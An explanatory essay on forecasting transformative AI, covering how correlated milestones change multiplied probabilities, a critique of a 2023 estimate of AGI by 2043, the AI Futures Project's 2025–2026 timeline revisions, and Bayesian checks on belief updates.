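Suppose a forecast comes true only if ten steps all succeed, and each step has a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose the steps depend on how hard AI is to build. Each has a 90% chance if AI is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard, and the forecaster considers easy and hard equally likely. A single step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is

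$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9^{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.3^{10} \approx 17\%$$

This probability is almost 29 times what it would be if the steps were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the easy world, where all ten steps succeed 35% of the time. In the hard world, they all succeed about once in 170,000 tries.

The chance is higher because each success is evidence that AI is easy, which improves the odds of the next step.

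| Steps that have succeeded | Probability that AI is easy | Chance that the next step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

Continuing the last column to the tenth step and multiplying all ten figures gives 17% again. So multiplication works as long as each figure is the chance of a step given that every earlier step succeeded. A failure also lowers the chances of later steps. If the first step fails, the probability that AI is easy to build drops to 12.5%, and the chance of the second step drops from 60% to 37.5%.

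For two steps with the same chance p in any given world, the probability that both succeed is

$$P(\text{both}) = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here p̄ is the average of p over the possible worlds, and Var(p) is its variance, the average squared distance from p̄. In the example, the formula gives 0.36 + 0.09, or 45%. Var(p) is small if the chance of success is similar in every world, so a forecaster can safely multiply the probabilities of milestones that hardly depend on the shared unknown.

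A shared unknown lowers the forecast when only one of several routes has to work. Two independent routes with a 60% chance each give an 84% chance that at least one succeeds. With the shared difficulty, that chance is 75%, because the routes tend to fail together. Someone who expects AGI because there are many ways to reach it should therefore check whether one obstacle could block them all.

### Ten probabilities for 2043

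Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities to get a forecast of 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which they take to be $25 an hour. It also has to be in use on a large scale by 2043.

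| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to stop | 90% |
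| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the other five to 38%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, and they discuss a well-known failure of the method. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each, and Trump won. A candidate who survives five stages is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth is probably above 50%. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 90% chance at every stage or a weak one with a 10% chance. Beforehand, his chance at each stage would still have been 50%, but his chance of getting through all six would have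 been 27%.

The ten steps to AGI also share causes. Better algorithms would make AGI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips it needs, and cheap AGI would attract investment in factories and robots. Estimating the ten probabilities without accounting for these links makes their product too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each figure already assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. They expect chip factories and power plants to grow much faster in a world on course for transformative AGI than otherwise. They also raise their estimates of some risks, since governments that see AGI coming may regulate it or even go to war over it. To check the method, they apply the same framework to 2100 and get a probability of 41%.

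### How much the reply answers

The reply is right about the arithmetic, because a product of properly conditional probabilities is exact. The 2100 forecast also shows that the method can produce a high number, but partly because it drops the step about fast learning and raises the estimates for chip and power production to 99%. It therefore does little to test the figures for 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handle a shared unknown well in their fifth step. Nobody knows how much computing AGI will need, and the more it needs, the more electricity and silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) it will require. They consider seven levels of need, weight them equally, and estimate the chance of meeting each one.

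| Wafers needed | Enough chips | Enough power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Average | 51% | 57% | 46% |

The chance of having both enough chips and enough power is 46%, higher than the 29% given by multiplying the two averages, because worlds with enough chips are mostly worlds in which AGI needs little computing, and those usually have enough power too.

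They don't fully carry the same reasoning from one step to the next. For the third step, they spread their belief evenly over ten levels of computation for running one AGI, from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second or less to 10<sup>25</sup> or more. Given their guesses about future hardware, an AGI at the lowest level has a 98% chance of costing under $25 an hour to run. The chance is 48% at the second level, 8% at the third, 2% at the fourth and practically zero above that. The average across all ten levels is the 16% in their list. By Bayes' rule, success at this step raises the combined probability of the two lowest levels from 20% to 94%.

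That is very informative about how many chips AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use part of this information, since their estimates for the fifth step assume that AGI needs about a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain. They still put two sevenths of the weight on the two levels where AGI needs a billion wafers or more, mainly because training might require that many. Removing those levels would raise the fifth step to 64% and the whole forecast from 0.4% to about 0.6%, so this link makes little difference to the forecast.

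The timing of AGI could matter more. In their derailment estimates, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it probably does so in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They say that anyone who expects it within five or ten years should lower these estimates substantially. For war, they multiply a 40% chance of a severe conflict by 2042 by a 75% chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% risk of derailment. If AGI would otherwise arrive around 2033, the period at risk is half as long, and at the same yearly risk the chance of a severe war falls to 23%. If only a quarter of such wars then caused a long enough delay, the risk of derailment would be 6%. Easy AI therefore makes the technical steps more likely and also leaves more time to recover from setbacks.

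The list also has five steps for events that might slow AI down and none for events that might speed it up. For example, an arms race between governments could increase spending on AI. A forecaster could include that possibility in the technical steps, but it is easier to overlook there than a war, which has its own row in the table.

The 0.4% forecast could be too low if its five technical figures aren't as conditional as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended. Suppose the figures are ordinary probabilities, averaged over an easy world and a hard world that are equally likely. For illustration, they might be 90%, 70%, 30%, 90% and 80% in the easy world, and 30%, 10%, 2%, 30% and 12% in the hard world. Each pair averages to the original figure, but the chance that all five steps succeed rises from 1.1% to 6.8%, and the full forecast rises from 0.4% to 2.6%.

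The forecast also has an upper limit, because the probability that several events all happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who think certain steps are correlated keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for the five technical steps gives 16%, or 6% after including the derailment risks. Even if all ten steps were as strongly correlated as possible, the forecast would be 16%.

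Shared causes could explain a forecast several times higher than 0.4%, but not one of 45%. Someone who forecasts 45% has to reject some of the figures, most likely the 16% for running costs, or argue that some steps are unnecessary. The robot step might be unnecessary, but removing it alone raises the forecast only to 0.7%.

It is hard to tell from a single probability whether a forecaster has imagined the earlier steps succeeding. Writing down two probabilities for each step, one that assumes the earlier steps succeeded and one that doesn't, would make this easier to check. If the two are nearly equal for a step that shares obvious causes with earlier ones, the forecaster has probably missed the link.

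### Research judgment as news about coding

The same kind of link appears in a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgment on tasks with checkable answers. One of the project's forecasters took this as a sign that the Automated Coder milestone was closer, because if human-level judgment is nearer than expected, human-level coding probably is too.

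In the earlier example, coding and judgment have separate difficulties, but the prior puts most of its weight on the two being alike. The chance that coding is easy is 55% overall, 78% if judgment is easy, and 36% if judgment is hard. Suppose a good result on a judgment test has an 80% chance if judgment is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Seeing that result would raise the chance that coding is easy from 55% to 68%, although the test involved no coding.

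The effect is much smaller for someone who has already seen agents write software well. In the same example, strong coding results alone raise the chance that coding is easy from 55% to 92%, and the judgment result would then raise it only to 95%. By 2026 there was plenty of direct evidence about coding, so the P-Zero result should have changed forecasts of automated coding only slightly.

A judgment test with checkable answers may partly measure the same abilities as coding tests. If so, treating it as separate evidence would count the same progress twice. Such a test is also weaker evidence about the open-ended judgment that METR and Epoch AI found lacking.

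### What an average can hide

When milestones share an unknown, the average outcome can be one that rarely happens. In the ten-step example, the expected number of successes is six whether or not the steps are linked. If the steps are independent, exactly six succeed 25% of the time. With the shared difficulty, that happens only 2.4% of the time, because an average of nine steps succeed if AI is easy to build and three if it is hard. Preparing for six successes therefore suits neither case, just as the 37.5% forecast in the three-difficulty example didn't match the probability at any of the difficulties.

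Building a scenario from the most likely outcome of each step is no better. Each step is more likely to succeed than fail, so all ten succeed in that scenario, but the chance of that happening is only 17%. A forecaster who wants a coherent scenario should first choose a value for the shared parameter and then work out what each milestone would look like given that value.

The 46% chance of enough chips and power is also an average over very different scenarios. Grouping the seven levels of need makes their differences easier to see.

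| Computing that AGI needs | Weight | Chance of enough chips and power | Electricity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: up to 1 million wafers | 43% | 94% | Up to about 10 gigawatts |
| Medium: 10 million wafers | 14% | 34% | About 100 gigawatts |
| High: 100 million wafers or more | 43% | 1% | 1,000 gigawatts or more |

This table is more useful than the single figure of 46% because it shows that supply is nearly certain to be sufficient in one large group of worlds and nearly certain to fall short in another. It also shows what to investigate, since better evidence about AGI's computing needs would substantially raise or lower the forecast.

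The weights change again for someone planning for the arrival of AGI, because 88% of the worlds with enough chips and power are in the low group and only 1% are in the high group. This affects Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's suggestion that dangerous AGI projects could be found by looking for the expensive, highly visible construction they would require. A project that needed 1,000 gigawatts would be impossible to hide, since the whole United States generates about 500. But a project in the low group would need less power than the 12 gigawatts of data centres OpenAI might have by the end of 2027, so governments might not be able to tell it from an ordinary data-centre expansion.

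## The AI Futures Project's forecast revisions, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes many of the parameter values behind its forecasts, and it updated the forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026. Readers can therefore often trace a changed date to the inputs that changed. Some changes came from new evidence, while others came about because the forecasters reread old evidence, rebuilt their model or changed the question they were answering.

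Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have given dates throughout.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

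The first four rows give medians. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone to reach than an Automated Coder. It arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

### AI 2027 and its first forecasting model

The group is best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that by the time they published, 2027 was only their most likely single year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, 2027 can be the most likely year even though more than half of the probability falls later.

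Many readers missed the difference between a most likely year and a median. When the group published a new model in December 2025, one reader took it to mean a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project's comments section that when the earlier forecast was published, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Part of the apparent delay came from comparing a most likely year with a median.

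*Timelines Forecast*, released with the AI 2027 scenario, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. It defines this as an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. One method extended METR's time-horizon trend. Another estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

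A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, criticised this model in detail in 2025, including its assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, growing from a one-hour horizon to 2,000 hours takes 31 months. Starting from a horizon 1,000 times shorter would add only nine months, compared with 45 if every doubling took 4.5 months. With this kind of growth, the forecast depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on what AI can do today.

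The group accepted several of titotal's points. It withdrew one of its arguments for superexponential growth, which concerned the difference between AI companies' public and internal models. It agreed that its RE-Bench forecasts didn't fit well with its time-horizon forecasts, and that leaving RE-Bench out might have been better. It also admitted that a graph it had shared wasn't typical of the model's results, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

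### December 2025: a new model and later dates

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, covers the whole path from current AI to superintelligence. It tracks effective compute, which grows as companies add chips and researchers and as AI speeds up the research. At each level of effective compute, the model combines the work of people and AI agents to estimate how fast coding gets done. The forecaster must also estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the December version, forecasters guessed the time horizon such a system must have and used METR's data to convert that into effective compute. In the later stages, AI's research judgment, which the group calls research taste, becomes a main driver of progress.

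According to the AI Futures Project, the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it included a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point. Suppose eight years of work remain at the pace people could manage alone. The work takes four years if AI doubles the average pace, but 6.4 years if AI raises it by a quarter. A forecaster who changes that one assumption moves the date by 2.4 years without having seen any new AI system.

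Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had already allowed for unknown errors in the old model. That model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he put his median at 2030. In December, his median for the slightly easier Automated Coder was early 2032.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, but their forecasts differed by more than two years. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, while Lifland estimated 125 years. Those figures are 5.4 doublings apart, or 30 months at the 5.5 months per doubling they then assumed. This difference alone could explain most of their disagreement, although accelerating growth would shrink its effect and they also differed on other inputs.

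A reader asked whether another year of data should make the forecast less uncertain. One of the forecasters expected that it would on average, but said the forecast can become more uncertain if the evidence moves the predicted date later. This is because compute and research staff grow more slowly further in the future, and each remaining step takes more years.

### April 2026: faster doublings and an easier target

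Three months later, both medians moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four main reasons.

| Change | Type of change |
|---|---|
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New evidence |
| Switch to METR's revised set of tasks | New measurement of mostly old evidence |
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | New evidence and a new reading of old evidence |
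| Kokotajlo's required horizon cut from three years to one | New judgment, prompted by Opus 4.6 |

METR's revised tasks could account for much of the shorter doubling time. They cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, a difference about as large as Lifland's whole revision. The new models still mattered, because they could have fallen below the fast trend but continued it.

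A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes shortens the forecast. Suppose the 80% time horizon starts at one hour, growth is steady, and a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one, a difference of 19 months. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which cuts another six months and brings the total to 44. The actual change was smaller, probably because progress in the full model already speeds up, which leaves less time to cut.

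Opus 4.6 affected the forecast in two ways. Its measured horizon supported the faster trend, and its "impressiveness" led Kokotajlo to lower the target. Lowering the target is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon suggested, since that would be evidence that an Automated Coder needs a shorter horizon than he had thought. But if he was impressed by the long horizon itself, he counted the same result twice.

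The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. It argued that if nobody at these companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt one, so by Bayes' rule the fact that some do expect it must be slight evidence in favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely these researchers would be to make the prediction if it were false, and people who choose to work at AI companies may be optimistic about AI either way.

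### August 2026: the three-parameter uplift model

In February, METR argued in a note on a simpler model that time horizon was too poorly defined to settle how fast its growth accelerates, and that rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter results. By August, the AI Futures Project also preferred uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue.

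The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If U<sub>0</sub> is the uplift now, U<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone and D is the doubling time, the wait is

$$T = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

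Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
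| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |
| 4x | 3.6 months | 20x | 10 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months |

The 4x figure comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04x is the low end of a METR trial that probably understates the benefit. The full model implies a target of 32x. Counting the ten months from the April survey would put the milestone in early 2027 instead of mid-2027.

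The table shows why the group likes this method. Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. With time horizons, raising the target from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. But the uncertainty has partly moved to the starting point. The extra speed at 4x is 75 times that at 1.04x, a difference of 31 months at five months per doubling. The new method is still an improvement, because researchers can measure current uplift with better trials, while nobody can check the horizon that an Automated Coder needs until one exists.

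The doubling time is uncertain as well. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 1.25x in a September 2025 survey and 4x in another seven months later. The extra speed therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25x to 3x, and doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

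Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct. The differences between the surveys are more of a problem. The earlier figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean. A small error in the earlier figure also has a large effect. If it were 1.15x instead of 1.25x, the extra speed would have grown 20-fold instead of 12-fold.

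A reader of the update questioned the target, arguing that a company with no programmers gains nothing from AI that speeds up programmers, however large the speed-up. One of the forecasters replied on the AI Futures Project's site that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair guide to how close AI is to doing all of the work.

The right target depends on how easily AI and people can replace each other. If both could do all the same work, a company would be equally willing to give up either one when they produced the same amount, which happens at an uplift of only 2x. If AI instead did 95% of coding instantly and couldn't do the rest, uplift would be 20x, but AI alone would never finish a project that needed the other 5%. Kokotajlo thinks uplift is already about 2x, and nobody thinks the Automated Coder has arrived, so AI and people clearly aren't interchangeable yet.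 The right target could still be well above or below 20x.

In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more tasks, and the model includes changes in the growth of compute and staff. With Kokotajlo's inputs, its uplift version has a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple formula's.

### Revenue and the other August changes

The leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the revenue method, the group extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Capability was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold yearly revenue growth, but the group expects a slowdown and uses a median of five- to sevenfold.

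Readers trusted this method least. Adoption and generous financing can raise revenue without any gain in capability, and competition can hold revenue down while capability improves. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and the share of computing power a company devotes to customers, and it tries to account for these factors when choosing parameter values.

The August forecasts, which now included those of a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, were as follows.

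| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were six or seven months earlier than in April. The two sets of forecasts are not fully comparable, because the group had also clarified its question. It now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Anyone who had allowed for delays would have to move their date earlier even without new evidence.

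The group also fixed an approximation in its code that had made the predicted dates too early by assuming that AI wasn't yet speeding up research. It added an allowance for the time needed to train new models with better algorithms, which slowed predicted progress after the Automated Coder.

Lifland and Halstead still adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

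### How much the agreement between methods is worth

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. The group admits that it may have chosen inputs that fitted its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first. Lifland was the exception, having seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

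Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they would have disagreed had they been wrong. Suppose three sound methods have a 60% chance of giving similar dates. If three strangers choose the inputs, unsound methods might have only a 10% chance of agreeing, so agreement would be six times as likely if the methods were sound. If one person with a firm view of the date chooses all the inputs, unsound methods might agree 50% of the time, and agreement would be only 1.2 times as likely if the methods were sound.

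Shared errors also limit how much an average of the three methods can improve on any one of them. If each has a typical error of s and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

If the error in each method's forecast has a standard deviation of 24 months, the error in the average of the three has a standard deviation of 14 months if the methods are independent, but 22 months if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation is plausible because all three methods use the same projections of compute and research staff and draw on the same few years of progress. If effective compute grew more slowly than the group expects, all three forecasts would be too early.

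The forecasters' results also suggest that a forecast depends more on who makes it than on the method used. Kokotajlo's three methods gave roughly similar results, but his final median and Lifland's were 26 months apart. Lifland's later adjustments explain part of that gap. The similarity of Kokotajlo's results would be more convincing if a different person had set the inputs for each method without knowing the others' answers.

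### Grading AI 2027

The group also compares events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) rated the speed of progress on each numerical prediction, where 1 matches the scenario and 0.5 is half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. The valuation reached $500 billion by October, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted.

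Other predictions did better. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

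The group's conversions imply that the scenario reaches an Automated Coder about 20 months after its start in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's speed, this would take 27 months, until the middle of 2027. At 60%, it would take 33 months, until early 2028. Kokotajlo treats this calculation as another forecasting method, and it led him to move his August median one month earlier.

The overall speed depends on how the group combines its measures. In February, averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The speed also depends on the comparison used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the group's old model, but only 0.66 times the speed of the graph that titotal criticised. By August the group had dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which had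 included the poor result on SWE-bench, and this may explain part of the later rise.

An average also doesn't show which measures are behind. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own estimate put coding uplift at only 17% of its predicted level, and that the 65% figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which had been at 80%, had since overtaken the prediction. Much of the shortfall in uplift came from the group lowering its estimate of how useful AI had been when the scenario began, and this change in the starting point makes the speed of progress hard to interpret.

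This affects the date because the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. By August 2026, 16 months had passed. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the world would have covered 12 months of its events, with eight left before the Automated Coder. Those eight would take about 11 months at the same speed, but 16 months if the speed fell to 50%. In February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, the projected date for full automation of coding moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

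Using a speed of 75% means counting each missed prediction as a delay, but some predictions can't usefully be called early or late, because events may have taken a different course. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring compute, but the group found no sign of this. It also doubted that leading American companies had reached the level of security it had described, and its largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

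The scenario may also be much further ahead of AI's measured performance on ordinary work than of its performance on benchmarks. According to Naam, the scenario's implied time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, though part of that gap was probably there from the start.

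### November 2026: research speed becomes the main evidence

The next update came less than three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's findings to mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That figure is roughly what results if total progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. They calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario, although in August AI's help with research had been one of the measures furthest behind.

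In the group's model, a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November had a probability below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. In August he had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist before 2028.

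| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

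The last method applies Bayes' rule by simulation. The group ran its August model with many combinations of parameter values and based the forecast on the runs that matched METR's estimate. This gives matching runs a likelihood of one and the rest zero. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because many of the runs that reached 1.7x in November had been growing faster than that.

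Filtering works well if the model includes the correct combination of parameters. When fewer than 4% of the runs remain after filtering, the model may be missing something. For example, a forecaster might start out 90% sure that the model is sound, and think that a speed-up this large has a 30% chance if it isn't. Seeing the speed-up would then raise the forecaster's probability that the model is unsound from 10% to about 45%. The group looked for reasons why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs.

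The 1.7x figure is also uncertain. If AI always caused 80% of the extra speed, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the total would put AI's contribution between about 1.2x and 2.6x. A forecaster should keep runs across this range and give more weight to the values that best fit METR's evidence.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the group attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but didn't rule out more compute for experiments. If Anthropic had doubled its experimental compute relative to the usual trend, that alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast, according to one model. Dividing the 1.9x acceleration by 1.24 leaves about 1.5x for AI and everything else. Tadepalli thinks such an increase in experimental compute is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more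 productive has good reason to give them more compute.

He also doubts Anthropic staff's reports of a 12x speed-up. He calculates that even a 7x speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. But OpenAI asked about the latest AI compared with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so 1.3x understates the total benefit.

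These reports greatly change the simple uplift formula's forecast. Assuming a doubling time of five months, an Automated Coder at 20x would be four months away if the 12x figure applied to coding, but 30 months away if the uplift were 1.3x.

Tadepalli's other main objection is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. METR's evidence covers progress towards that point, but not whether such an AI could quickly learn to do everything else that experts do. People with long timelines often expect that collecting data from other fields will be slow. The group's model treats the remaining progress as further AI research, so its forecast of expert-level AI before 2028 rests partly on an assumption that METR didn't test.

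Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, part of the November revision was a late response to evidence the forecasters had discounted until METR confirmed it.

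## Tests of whether beliefs are being revised well

Mowshowitz complained that forecasters moved too late in 2026. Nobody can yet test this by scoring forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but forecasters can check their revisions against the limits Bayes' rule sets on how a forecast should change before the answer is known. They can also score their predictions of nearer events.

### Conservation of expected evidence

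Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster expects to hold after the next observation. This rule, conservation of expected evidence, comes from splitting the event A according to whether the observation E occurs:

$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

The three-difficulty example follows this rule, because its forecasts of 56% with the agent milestone and 23% without it average to the original 37.5% when weighted by the chance of each outcome. If the forecaster instead planned to move to 56% after the milestone but stay at 37.5% without it, the average would be about 45%. They should then either forecast about 45% now or accept that a missed deadline makes AGI less likely.

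The rule applies to probabilities and mean dates, but not to medians. Suppose AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, and a forecaster gives 2030 a probability of 55%. A test will soon change that probability to either 90% or 20%, with equal chances. The mean date is 2039 now and will be 2032 or 2046 after the test, which average to 2039. The median is 2030 now and will be 2030 or 2050 after the test, which average to 2040. A forecaster can therefore expect their median to move later without having made a mistake.

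Mean dates have a different weakness. They are infinite if there is any chance that AGI never arrives, or if the arrival time follows a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1. The probability of AGI by a fixed date avoids both problems, so a series of such probabilities is easier to check than a series of medians.

### Predictable updates

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay about existential risk from misaligned AI. He had noticed people becoming much more worried after using a new model such as GPT-4. This made sense for anyone who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, but those who had should have been worried already.

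The rule limits how far a forecaster can expect a probability to rise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they will later hold a probability of 30% or more. Even if the probability would otherwise drop to zero, its expected future value is at least 0.5 × 30%, so they should hold at least 15% today. In general, the chance that a probability will grow to at least x times its present size can't exceed 1/x.

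The chance that a probability will halve has no matching limit. A 10% forecast can have a 60% chance of falling to 5% if it otherwise rises to 17.5%. The limit on falls comes from applying the same rule to the chance that the event doesn't happen. Someone who is 99.99% sure of an event can have at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

These limits are strict for very low forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043 a probability of 0.4%, which implies at most a 4% chance that evidence will ever justify raising it to 10%. In 2023, Erdil said that a certain stage of progress would move him from 6% to 30%, so by the same reasoning he could consistently give that stage a probability of at most 20%.

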